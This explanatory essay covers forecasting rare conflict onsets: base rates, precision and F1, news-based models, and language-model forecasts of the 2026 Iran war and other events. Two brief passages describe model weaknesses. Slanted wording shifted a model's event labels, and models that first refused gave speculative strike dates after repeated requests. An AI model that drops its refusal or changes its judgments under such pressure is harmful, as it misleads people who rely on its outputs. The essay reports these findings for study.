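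Recall is the share of onsets that a system flags, here 18 out of 21, or 86%. Precision is the share of alarms followed by an onset, here 18 out of 251, or 7%. Overall accuracy, like the Brier score, barely penalizes missing events this rare. A forecaster who always predicted stability would have been right 98% of the time, compared with 81% for the model.

Precision also depends on how researchers choose their cases. Onsets made up a quarter of the matched sample, and 87% of the cases in the top tenth of risk became unstable. In the worldwide test, onsets made up less than 2% of cases, and 14 of the roughly 125 country-years in the top tenth, or 11%, were onsets.

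Even the worldwide test was easier than live forecasting, because the researchers had already chosen the four inputs using data up to 2003. They later added four onsets that they had not used to choose the inputs, and the model had placed three of them in the top fifth. This result is encouraging, but it is based on only four cases.

Regime type and infant mortality usually change slowly, so the model is better at identifying where instability is likely than when it will start. If a country ranks in the top fifth for risk six years in a row and civil war starts in the sixth, the test counts five false alarms and one correct forecast.

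### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a system flags 80% of conflict onsets and gives false alarms in 5% of quiet cases. With a base rate of 1%, 1,000 cases include 10 onsets and 990 quiet cases. The system flags 8 of the onsets and about 50 of the quiet cases, so only 8 of its roughly 58 alarms, or about 14%, are right.

The precision of the same system changes enormously with the base rate:

| Base rate | Recall | Precision | F1 |
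|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 91% | 0.85 |
| 1% | 80% | 14% | 0.24 |
| 0.2% | 80% | 3% | 0.06 |

F1 combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1. It is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is low if either is low. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't count quiet cases that a system correctly leaves unflagged. But F1 depends on the base rate, and indiscriminate alarms can raise it. If 20% of cases are onsets, predicting an onset every time gives a precision of 20%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.33.

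An alarm with 14% precision can still be useful. It raises the estimated risk from the 1% base rate to 14%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to 0.2%. For half its alarms to be correct, the system would have to cut false alarms from 5% of quiet cases to 0.8% without missing more onsets.

### The hard problem

The base rates of 40% and 0.2% in the table are roughly those Mueller and Rauh (2021) found in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* for countries just out of conflict and countries long at peace. They counted a month as one of conflict if armed conflict, including terrorist attacks, killed at least one person. In the month after violence stops, the chance that it starts again is close to 40%. After two years of peace, the monthly chance is about 0.5%, and after ten years it is about 0.2%, or about 2.4% a year. Almost 90% of outbreaks happen within two years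 of the country's last conflict.

Renewed violence is easy to predict. A forecaster who knows only how recently people died in fighting can identify most of the countries where fighting will break out next month. But most policymakers already know that a country just out of a civil war is at risk. Forecasts are more useful for countries that look safe, where there is no recent violence to base a prediction on. Mueller and Rauh call this the hard problem, and test forecasts on countries that have had no deaths from armed conflict for at least ten years.

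Their model uses conflict history and news text. The conflict history consists of the number of months since the last death, since the last month with 50 deaths, and since the last month with 500. The text comes from more than four million articles from three newspapers and two news services. A program sorts the words in these articles into 30 topics, such as terrorism, trade and religion, and measures how much of each country's coverage falls under each topic. A random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, uses both the history and the topics to estimate the probability of an outbreak in the next month. For every month from February 2005 to August 2020, the researchers trained the model on earlier data only and compared its forecast with what happened.

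The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case that ended in an outbreak than to one that did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Information used | AUC, all countries | AUC, at peace for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict history | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News text | 0.84 | 0.79 |
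| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across all countries, adding news data to a model based on conflict history does not improve its predictions. The history model scores 0.92, mostly because it ranks countries with recent violence above peaceful ones. Among countries that have long been at peace, it scores 0.53, which is no better than guessing, and all the predictive skill comes from the news data.

Before conflict broke out in these peaceful countries, newspapers devoted almost twice as large a share of their coverage to terrorism as in other months. They wrote less about trade, transport and the economy, so a fall in ordinary business news is also a warning sign. Economists have closely studied commodity prices as a cause of civil war, but a cause need not be a good predictor of when a war starts, and the prices of 60 export commodities did not reliably improve the forecasts.

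An AUC of 0.79 is impressive for such cases, but it doesn't make alarms reliable. Suppose the model's risk scores for outbreaks and for quiet months follow bell curves of equal width. If the model gives false alarms in 5% of quiet months, an AUC of 0.79 means it catches about 31% of outbreaks. With outbreaks in 0.2% of months, only about one alarm in 80 is followed by an outbreak. The AUC is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.86.

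Two of the model's errors show how much its score depends on the definition of armed conflict. In Lesotho in August 2014, soldiers fired shots in what many called a coup attempt. The model's risk estimate rose during the crisis, but the test counts this as a false alarm because the Uppsala data recorded no conflict deaths. In Belarus, the data recorded armed conflict in August 2020, and the model gave no warning. In Tunisia and Cameroon, the estimated risk stayed high for a long time before violence began. Those early warnings could have been useful, but a test of one-month forecasts counts nearly all of them as false alarms.

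### Forecasting how many people will die

Governments also need to know how bad a conflict will get. ViEWS, an early-warning system from Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, forecasts deaths from armed conflict, and its team runs competitions for other forecasters. Entrants in the first competition predicted changes in the number of battle deaths. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) introduces the second, in which entrants predicted the number of deaths in each country each month, with a measure of uncertainty.

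Forecasts for peaceful countries need to give a probability for each range of deaths, because a single predicted death toll can't show a small chance of a disaster. Suppose a country has a 98% chance of no deaths next month and a 2% chance of a war that kills 500 people. The median forecast is zero, which hides the risk of war. The mean is ten, which would not be the death toll in either case.

*Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) describes one entry in a forecasting competition. It reports that teams had to submit their forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 by the end of June 2024, and that the organizers stored them securely until the outcomes were known, so no information about the outcomes could leak into the forecasts. The entry's model estimates how likely a country is to move from one state, such as peace, to another, such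 as war. It can estimate a separate probability for the rare move from peace to war, but it has few examples to learn from.

*Forecasting Geopolitical Events with a Sparse Temporal Fusion Transformer* (Huang and Hampton, 2025) describes why standard machine learning does badly on data that is mostly zeros with occasional bursts. The study used weekly counts of news-reported events, from diplomatic talks to fighting, in 97 provinces of five Middle Eastern countries. About 93% of the counts were zero. The median of the rest was 3, but one in a hundred of them exceeded 120. A model trained to minimize its average error across all these series smooths over sudden bursts, so it forecasts too few events when violence surges.

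Their system, which won a US government competition in 2023, adds a local correction when a burst seems likely. It applies this correction if last week's count was among the highest 5% for that series, or if the main forecast is less than 70% of last week's count. Both rules depend on a high count last week, so the correction helps the system follow a burst that has already started but can't predict its first week.

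### Errors in the data

Event counts come largely from news reports, so they can change when reporting changes. Huang, Chen and Scott (2026) warn in *Bayesian Deep Count Regression and Anomaly Detection* that shifts in media coverage or coding can look like real changes in violence. For example, if several news organizations send reporters to a neglected war and recorded deaths rise by 40% as a result, a system that defines escalation as a 30% rise will record an escalation even if the fighting hasn't changed.

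Language models can read and classify reports much faster than people, but they introduce errors of their own. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tested how well models classify events, not how well they forecast them. The models had to sort 1,000 event descriptions from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon into six types, such as battles, protests and violence against civilians. The correct labels came from Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), a widely used database of political violence.

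Four small general-purpose models, with three to seven billion parameters, correctly labelled 62% to 70% of events in Cameroon and 65% to 79% in Nigeria. Two models that the researchers fine-tuned on African events from ACLED labelled 94% to 97% correctly. Part of this advantage may just come from training on ACLED's own coding conventions.

The errors were also systematic. One general model, Gemma, labelled about 18% of battles as violence against civilians and never made the opposite mistake. Adding a hostile phrase to event descriptions changed up to two-thirds of a general model's labels in Cameroon. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated this sensitivity to wording, but the fine-tuned models still treated government forces more favourably than other armed groups in similar situations. A forecasting model trained on such labels would inherit the bias.

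### Language models with only a country's name

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested whether uneven news coverage also affects language models' forecasts. The study compared the number of English-language articles with the number of recorded conflict events in 22 countries from January 2020 to February 2026. Israel had about 64 articles per event, more than 200 times Myanmar's 0.29. Ukraine had 1.1 million articles but also the most recorded events, so it had only about 4 articles per event.

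The task was to predict whether deaths over 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level. This tests escalation, mostly in countries already at war, so it differs from Mueller and Rauh's hard problem. The test set had 660 cases, 30 for each country, and 132 were escalations. Nemkova gave two language models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, only the country's name and the dates.

For comparison, the study used a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Its eleven inputs were measures of recent violence, such as total deaths, the largest single event, and whether deaths had risen over the past two weeks. None identified the country being forecast. The table shows F1 scores for three groups of countries, those with few, a medium number of, and many articles per event.

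| Forecaster | Few articles | Middle | Many articles | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts escalation | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least coverage, but escalation occurred in 53. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from the four countries with the most coverage (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland), so it missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. The regression predicted all five, with 17 false alarms.

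GPT-4o in effect forecast the status quo for those four countries. It was right in 115 of 120 cases, an accuracy of 96%, compared with 86% for the regression.

The regression did slightly better than both language models overall, but it tied with Llama in the countries with little coverage. In those countries, 25% of all cases were escalations, and 34 of the regression's 117 alarms were correct, a precision of 29%. An alarm therefore raised the estimated risk of escalation by only four percentage points.

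Nemkova concludes that language models categorize countries instead of forecasting. The models could hardly have done anything else, because the prompt gave only a country's name and a date, with no information about whether violence was rising. The result shows that models forecast poorly when they rely on a country's reputation instead of current information.

It is less clear that news coverage explains the pattern. Among countries in the middle group, GPT-4o missed all eleven escalations in Ethiopia and all eight in Lebanon, but predicted every one in Haiti, Mali and Sudan. These predictions seem to match a country's reputation for continual violence better than the number of articles about it. The study was also done without access to the models' training data, so it couldn't establish what the data contained.

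In a second test, Nemkova added the number of conflict events in each of three earlier months to the prompt. Llama's overall F1 fell from 0.374 to 0.252 and GPT-4o's from 0.333 to 0.168. This is more troubling, because relevant information made the forecasts worse. Nemkova argues that the models cannot interpret the trend. But the comparison with the regression is uneven, because the regression had death counts and data from the most recent 30 days, while the language models got event counts that stopped before then. The regression was also fitted to 968 earlier cases, whereas the language models saw no worked examples.

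Both language models date from 2024 and could not search for news, so the study is weak evidence about the AI forecasters of late 2026, which do search. It is better evidence against using a chatbot without search access for early warning of conflict.

### Asking a model to reconsider

*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, August 2026) tested the same two models with much more evidence. Each prompt included conflict statistics for the past 60 days, economic and social indicators, topics from text, and the risk scores of two machine-learning models. The language model had to predict whether deaths over the next 14 days would exceed 130% of their recent level. The 310 test cases came from Ethiopia, Myanmar, Somalia, Sudan and Ukraine, and 65 were escalations.

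One study tested which part of self-reflection, where a model reviews its own answer, improves forecasts. Llama's F1 was 0.278 with a single answer. Asking it to reflect raised this to 0.297, and adding five diagnostic questions made no difference (0.296). Llama scored highest, at 0.379, when it named its main source of uncertainty and then received a matching instruction, such as to compare conflicting sources or give more weight to recent evidence. It scored 0.338 when the instruction was chosen at random, but the difference isn't statistically significant. With GPT-4o, random instructions did slightly better than matched ones.

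These gains are less impressive when compared with predicting escalation every time, which gives an F1 of 0.347 because 65 of the 310 cases were escalations. Llama's single answers scored lower than that, and the best version scored only slightly higher. The best version caught 44 escalations instead of 25, but its alarms rose from about 115 to about 167, more than half of all cases, and most of the additional alarms were false.

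After recalibration, every version's probabilities had a Brier score of 0.165 or 0.166, while giving every case the base rate of 21% would score 0.166. The probabilities therefore contained almost no information about which cases would escalate, even though the prompts included risk scores from two statistical models. The study doesn't report how accurate those risk scores were on their own, so it can't show whether the language model improved them or made them worse.

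On 300 cases from 12 other countries, neither kind of reflection significantly improved on a single answer. A developer who chose the best version based on the first five countries would have seen little improvement in the other 12.

### Combining statistical and language models

A forecast can be improved by combining it with a less accurate one, if the two make different mistakes. Suppose a statistical model gives a 20% risk to each of 100 cases, and 20 of them escalate. Its Brier score is 0.160. A language model gives 70% to 40 of the cases, of which 14 escalate, and 30% to the other 60, of which 6 escalate. It overstates the risk in both groups and has a much worse score of 0.218, but it gives higher forecasts to the cases that are more likely to escalate. Moving the statistical model's forecasts 23% of the way towards the language model's changes them to 31.5% and 22.3%, and improves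 the Brier score to 0.155.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out when this happens. Let g be the existing forecast, f the language model's forecast and y the outcome (1 or 0). The combined forecast is g + λ(f − g), and the weight λ that gives the best Brier score is

λ = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²]

where E stands for the average over all questions. The weight is positive if the language model tends to be higher than the existing forecast when that forecast is too low, and lower when it is too high. Large disagreements are useless if they are unrelated to the existing forecast's errors.

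Four language models answered 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or statistical models, without seeing that forecast or searching for news. The best model had a Brier score of 0.095, compared with 0.076 for the existing forecasts after recalibration. A combination of all the forecasts scored 0.073, an improvement of 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%). On 1,173 later questions, the gain was about as large in absolute terms, but its confidence interval included zero.

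Only 72 of the questions came from ACLED's conflict data. For these, the existing forecast was an average of several statistical models, and adding the language models improved its Brier score from 0.155 to 0.149. The confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.0006 to 0.0124, so the language models may have added nothing. These questions also weren't mainly about rare outbreaks, since a competent forecaster would get a Brier score far below 0.15 on events with a 1% or 2% chance.

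The language models got more weight in the combination where few people had traded or forecast (0.20 in the least busy quarter of market and crowd questions, against 0.03 in the busiest). This is a correlation, but it suggests that they might help most with countries that no market or crowd follows. Showing the language models the existing forecast before they answered improved their own accuracy but cut their value to the combination by about half, because their forecasts moved towards the existing one and corrected fewer of its errors. It is therefore better to get the language model's forecast before showing it the existing one, as Cassi does with market prices.

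A fixed weight can cause errors in the combined forecast when probabilities are small. Suppose the language model's weight, λ, is 0.1 and a statistical model correctly gives a peaceful country a 0.2% risk for the next month. If the language model habitually gives such countries 5%, the combined forecast is 0.7%, more than three times too high. If it finds credible reports of a mutiny and forecasts 40%, the combined forecast rises only to 4.2%, which may be far too low. A developer could fit a separate weight for peaceful countries, but would have few outbreaks to fit it to.

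No one seems to have published a test of a current frontier model with search on many cases of conflict onset. Tiwari and colleagues used open models with at most 120 billion parameters, and the forecasts that AI systems made during the 2026 Middle East war concern a single conflict. Newer models are much better forecasters on ordinary questions, and they can read local reports that Mueller and Rauh's topic counts reduce to a few percentages. These advantages probably help at least somewhat with forecasting conflict, but nobody has shown how much they help in countries long at peace.

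For now, someone who needs such forecasts should start with a statistical model, because it ranks all countries by the same method and its past rate of false alarms is known. News is most worth adding for peaceful countries, where conflict history is nearly useless. A language model might explain why the news has changed and adjust the statistical forecast, but its adjustments should stay small until they have been tested against enough outbreaks. At a monthly risk of 0.2%, 100 countries long at peace would provide only two or three outbreaks in a typical year.

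## Forecasts of surprise decisions and breaks with the past

A forecaster's record is a good guide to new cases only if crises keep arising in the same way. When that changes, which is called distribution shift, a forecaster who was right on average in the past can be wrong in the same direction on every new case. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of fighting to each of 400 crises, and 20 of them end in fighting. The true chance then rises to 15%, but the forecaster still gives 5% to each of the next 40 crises, and six end in fighting instead of the expected two. Across all 440 crises, 26 ended in fighting, or 5.9%, so the full record still looks well calibrated. The error shows up only if the latest 40 are checked separately. If the true chance were still 5%, six or more of those 40 would end in fighting only about 1.4% of the time.

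### A changed process or a hidden decision

An unlikely event can surprise forecasters for two reasons. The process that produces such events may have changed, so that the old base rate no longer applies, or the process may be the same but a few people made a decision in secret. A secret decision can surprise even a perfectly calibrated forecaster, so forecasters should raise their probabilities for later cases only if they think the process has changed.

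A single event is some evidence that the risk has changed. Suppose a forecaster believes that a government has a 2% chance of attacking a neighbour in any quarter, but allows a 10% chance that something has changed and the true figure is now 10%. The forecast for the next quarter is 2.8%. If the government attacks, the probability of a change rises from 10% to 36%, and the next forecast is 4.9%. A second attack raises the forecast to 7.9%. It takes about 19 quiet quarters, or nearly five years, to cancel the effect of one attack. A forecaster who rules out a change will still say 2% after any number of attacks, and prompts that favour the status quo push AI forecasters in that direction.

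Some forecasts depend almost entirely on the chance of a break with the past. In Sentinel's *Global Risks Weekly Roundup #26/2026* (2026), a team of human forecasters gave a 3.4% chance that more than 5,000 members of Pakistan's security forces would be killed in 2026. Pakistan's interior minister had put the number for 2025 at just over 1,000, so reaching 5,000 would probably take a new kind of war. Individual forecasts ranged from 0.1% to 15%, and the higher ones allowed for escalation with Baloch separatists or the Taliban government in Afghanistan, the likelihood of which can't be determined from the 2025 death toll.

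### The capture of Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, at his home. Rogelberg (2026), in *One Polymarket user made more than $400,000 in profits*, reports that the prediction market Polymarket had put the chance of his capture by 31 January as low as 5.5%, and that Kalshi had given a 7% chance that he would leave office before February. Axios' *Someone made a huge profit predicting Maduro's capture* reports a Kalshi price of about 13 cents, equivalent to a 13% chance, perhaps because it was recorded at a different time.

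The prices moved only a few hours before the news broke. Axios reports that Polymarket's contract on Maduro losing power had stayed in the low single digits for weeks, then began to climb shortly before 10 p.m. Eastern time on 2 January. A second contract, on whether he would be in US custody, rose slightly at about 3 a.m. and jumped at about 4:20, around the time of President Trump's announcement.

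One Polymarket account aroused suspicion because its owner had opened it less than a week before the raid, bet only on Maduro's exit and a US war with Venezuela, and placed some of the bets within a day of the raid. A stake of just over $30,000 returned $436,759.61, which implies an average price of 7 or 8 cents per one-dollar contract. The government had not told even senior members of Congress about the raid, so Rogelberg infers that anyone with inside knowledge would have been near the top of the government or in a key military role. Polymarket's rules ban trading on such knowledge, and nobody has shown that this trader had any.

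Luck is a possible explanation, since a bet at 7 cents should win about one time in fourteen and the press doesn't cover new accounts that lose. The timing is harder to explain by luck. If the trader did know about the raid, the bet carried information about a secret decision into a public price, which is one of the few ways an outside forecaster could learn of such a decision. But an AI forecaster would have had to check the price on the evening of 2 January to see it rise, and even then could not have told an insider's bet from a rumour.

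Maduro's capture doesn't show that 5.5% or 7% was a bad forecast. Events with a 6% chance happen about once in 17 cases, and prediction markets list many such events at once. A fair test needs a set of cases chosen beforehand, such as every contract on a leader losing power that trades near 6% a month before its deadline. If the prices are accurate, about 1.2 events should happen on average in a set of 20 independent contracts. Three events would be weak evidence that the prices were too low, since the chance of three or more is 11%. Four would be fairly good evidence, since the chance of four or more is only 3%.

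A larger set of events could also help separate the two explanations. If about 6% of the events happen, the prices were fair for people without inside knowledge, and the surprises came from hidden decisions. If events become much more frequent after a certain date, the process has probably changed. The United States bombed Iran in June 2025, captured Maduro in January 2026 and attacked Iran again eight weeks later, so a base rate for US attacks from earlier years may be too low. But one president ordered all three operations, so they are weaker evidence about leaders in general than three decisions by different governments.

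### The strikes on Iran

Before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the Jerusalem Post pressed four AI models to name the exact date of a US strike. According to OECD's *AI Models Pressured to Predict US Strike Date on Iran*, some refused at first but gave speculative dates when the newspaper repeated the request. A date obtained this way is weak evidence of forecasting ability, since the models had no access to the decision and a reporter can keep asking until one guesses.

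Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, ran a more careful test. They picked 11 points between 27 February and 6 March and gave five language models the news published before each one. The articles came from 12 outlets and grew in number from 158 at the first point to 1,787 at the last. At each point the models gave probabilities for three to five questions about what would happen next, 42 questions in all. Each answer scored 1 minus the gap between its probability and the outcome, so readers can work out the probabilities from the published scores. The table shows two answers from 27 February, the day before the attack.

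| Model | US strikes on Iran | US puts sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 75% | 65% |

These forecasts of a strike are far higher than the market's 5.5% for Maduro's capture. One reason is that the preparations for a strike were public, whereas a raid by a small force can be prepared less visibly. News reports described the largest US force in the region since 2003, including two carrier groups, and several models' forecasts included the argument that withdrawing it without a deal would damage the president's credibility too much.

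The two columns aren't very consistent. The percentages needn't add up to exactly 100%, because a government can favour talks and still attack, but they add up to between 126% and 140%. The researchers asked each question separately. The models' answers about strikes emphasized the military build-up, while GPT-5.4's and Gemini's answers about diplomacy emphasized reports of progress at talks in Geneva. Asked how the dispute would end, all five models predicted a fairly quick diplomatic settlement, with the build-up serving as pressure. A minister who asked only one of these questions would get a very different impression from a colleague who asked another.

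The 75% to 90% forecasts do not prove that AI can foresee an attack. The question had no deadline, so a model could have been forecasting a strike within a day or within a year. The study also chose its points in time in hindsight, after the war had begun, and included no days when a similar build-up did not lead to an attack. If the models had given 80% every day for the previous month, the forecast on 27 February would have been no warning that an attack was about to start.

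The third problem is leakage, because the articles given to the models seem to have contained later news. The researchers chose a war that began after the models' training had ended, so the models couldn't have learned the outcome in training. At the second point in time, just after the first US and Israeli strikes, one question was whether Iran would retaliate. Claude gave 95% and listed Iranian strikes on US bases in five countries as having already happened. It also named Mojtaba Khamenei as the new supreme leader, an appointment that the study dates to 3 March. GPT-5.4 and Gemini, with the same articles, still described a US attack as something that might happen. A likely cause is that news sites updated their pages after publication, and the researchers' program filed the new text under the old date. Such updates could also have affected the forecasts of 27 February.

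### How the models judged the war

Once the war had begun, the models did better on some subjects than on others:

| Subject | Average score |
|---|---|
| Economic shocks | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war | 0.74 |
| Spread to other countries | 0.67 |
| Political signals and leadership | 0.67 |
| All questions | 0.72 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models are more reliable on economics and logistics, where cause and effect are fairly clear, than on what leaders intend. For example, the models correctly reasoned that insurers could effectively close the Strait of Hormuz by refusing to cover ships, even if Iran did not block it. The conclusion is plausible, but the economic questions were probably also easier. One asked whether attacks on oil tankers could make oil prices volatile.

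The score is a poor measure because it isn't a proper scoring rule. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% scores 0.58 on average, but a forecast of 100% scores 0.70. The researchers note that bold answers can inflate a model's score and make models hard to compare. GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall score, 0.63, which may be due to caution as much as to poor judgment.

Such a score is a poor measure of skill at forecasting rare events, as the question on nuclear weapons shows. On 2 March, after strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities, the models put the probability that nuclear weapons would be used in the war at between 3% and 15%. Their average was 9%, about what Laplace's rule gives for one nuclear crisis after ten that passed without nuclear use. Because nobody used a nuclear weapon, they scored 0.91, one of the best results in the study, but a model that answered 0% would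 have scored a perfect 1.

Many of the models' worst errors came from expecting too much escalation. On average, they gave an 82% chance that Iran would withdraw from its non-proliferation commitments, and Gemini gave 95%. When the United States began evacuating its citizens on 3 March, they gave a 55% to 70% chance that it would use ground forces if the conflict escalated further. Neither had happened when the researchers settled the questions, at least a week later. Both could still have happened after that, so some of these errors may have been about timing. For comparison, Sentinel's human forecasters later gave a 39% chance that the United States would have more than 1,000 troops on the ground in Iran before July, with individual forecasts ranging from 20% to 55%.

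Models with similar explanations sometimes gave different probabilities. When missiles flew towards British bases on Cyprus, Gemini gave a 65% probability that Britain would join the war directly, and its explanation relied heavily on opposition politicians' calls for this. Claude gave 18%, and its explanation included the navy's lack of warships in the Gulf. The study groups GPT-5.4 with Claude because their explanations were similar, but GPT-5.4 gave 55%, which is much closer to Gemini's probability.

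Some models correctly identified a break with the past. Iran had responded weakly to US strikes in the 12-day war of June 2025, which was the obvious precedent. Several models set that precedent aside on the grounds that Iran's leaders had survived one US attack and were now less afraid of a larger war. All five models gave a broader campaign a probability of at least 65%, and one followed. This is only partly to the models' credit, because commentators had made the same argument in the articles the models used.

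The models were slower to predict how long the war would last. In the war's first days, Claude forecast a ceasefire framework within two to eight weeks, and Qwen and Kimi forecast that the fighting would ease within two to six. By 6 March, Claude's estimate was six to twelve weeks, and Gemini forecast that hostilities would take three to six months to end. Sentinel reported that the United States and Iran attacked each other again in late June, 17 weeks after the first strikes, before renewing a ceasefire. The two sides had reached an interim accord by then, as the early forecasts of negotiations suggested, but the war did not end as quickly or cleanly as those forecasts predicted.

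The models also changed how they interpreted a question that had no fixed criteria. At each time point, the researchers asked whether the conflict would become a global war. At first the models interpreted this as direct fighting between great powers and rated it unlikely. After the fighting closed the Strait of Hormuz, they described a "globalized regional war" that was damaging trade and energy supplies everywhere. That description may be sensible, but the change in meaning makes it impossible to tell how far their estimate of a war between great powers had moved.

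### Underestimates of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress are the best-documented recent case of repeated errors in one direction. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, meaning one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November, AI produced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The question was not chosen in hindsight, since the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel had already put a version of it to 277 experts and 58 superforecasters in August and September 2025, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

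As with Maduro, one event forecast at 5% proves little, but this one fits a pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. Superforecasters, despite having the best records on geopolitics, therefore did worse than company leaders with a commercial interest in optimism.

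Alexander reports that some experts see no special failure here. One argument for their view is that the errors are linked, as they are for questions about a single crisis. If AI improves faster than expected in some year, forecasts about mathematics, programming and cybersecurity will all be too low. If forecasters are equally likely to guess too high or too low each year, they have a one in eight chance of guessing too low three years in a row, and may miss dozens of questions as a result.

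Forecasts of AI benchmark scores also support this view. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close to the actual results. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters had failed to extend the trend. Others had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores that might alarm people, so part of the error came from misjudging the companies' behaviour rather than the technology.

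Other forecasters have overestimated how fast AI would progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions, and four of the five it had settled by September 2026 were too optimistic, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came true when Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42 that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario of rapid progress and found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that influential forecasts also greatly exaggerate the length of the tasks AI can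 complete in real work. At an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure.

The evidence of a bias is therefore fairly good for superforecasters, but not for everyone who forecasts AI. A natural explanation is that superforecasters learned to expect slow change because that was usually right on the questions they had practiced on. The same habit could make them, and AI systems trained on similar questions, too slow to adjust to a period with more wars.

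But this is not a reason for them to raise all their forecasts of war. AI progress has long followed measurable trends, and many forecasters erred by not extending them. No similar trend shows how ready a government is to attack. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) makes a related point about people who are good at forecasting AI. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's scenario from before *AI 2027*, the technical predictions mostly held up, while most of those about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. Geopolitical errors also vary in direction. In the Iran war, the same models overestimated the chance of escalation and underestimated how long the fighting would last. As in AI forecasting, though, errors in geopolitical forecasts tend to be linked.

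### Unusual political events in the United States

Experts can also be too pessimistic about breaks with the past. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, has found that experts' forecasts of harmful political events tend to be too high, and it now lowers them to match how often such events have happened. Its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) compared the adjusted forecasts of 568 political scientists with those of the Metaculus community and three AI forecasters (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch) on six events that were once almost unthinkable in the United States.

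| Event | Period | Lowest to highest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Officials block or remove a nominee for statewide office from the ballot | 2025–2026 | 2–5% |
| The president suspends habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court | 2027–2028 | 4–11% |
| The government charges a journalist under the Espionage Act | 2027–2028 | 13–30% |
| Two or more losing candidates in close races for governor or senator refuse to concede | 2025–2026 | 14–42% |
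| An official tells federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order | 2027–2028 | 11–45% |
| The Justice Department announces an investigation or prosecution of a leading opponent | 2027–2028 | 46–61% |

Bright Line Watch describes disagreement as lowest for the first two events, which is true in percentage points. In relative terms, though, forecasts differ more on suspending habeas corpus, where the highest is almost three times the lowest, than on investigating an opponent, where the highest is 1.3 times the lowest.

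Neither the human nor the AI forecasters consistently gave higher probabilities. The three AI forecasters put the chance of candidates refusing to concede at 26% to 42%, while the experts put it at 14% and Metaculus at 17%. On court orders, the Metaculus community gave 45%, and the experts and AI forecasters all gave 24% or less. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) dates Mantic's forecasts to 16 June and the Metaculus figures to 11 August, so up to eight weeks of news may explain some of the gaps.

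The comparison also covered other questions from a Metaculus series on threats to democracy. Two of these involved a different kind of surprise, where thorough reading of public evidence was enough to find the answer. The Metaculus community gave a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post by the end of 2026. But Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had filed to run for Congress in January, less than six months after leaving active duty. Preseen and FutureSearch found this and gave 100% and 99%. The community gave a 13% chance that a cabinet agency would award a benefit worth $100 million to a company that had already spent $1 million on a group linked to the president. FutureSearch gave 92%, citing a Homeland Security contract with the prison company GEO Group, and Metaculus then resolved the question as yes.

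The same thoroughness led to many false claims that something had already happened. On four other questions, Preseen, FutureSearch or both gave high probabilities because of past events that Bright Line Watch did not think met the criteria. For example, Preseen gave 98% to a state losing its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while Metaculus gave 3%. When an AI gives a very high probability to an apparently unlikely event, the evidence it cites is therefore worth reading, but the probability is unreliable until someone has checked how the criteria apply.

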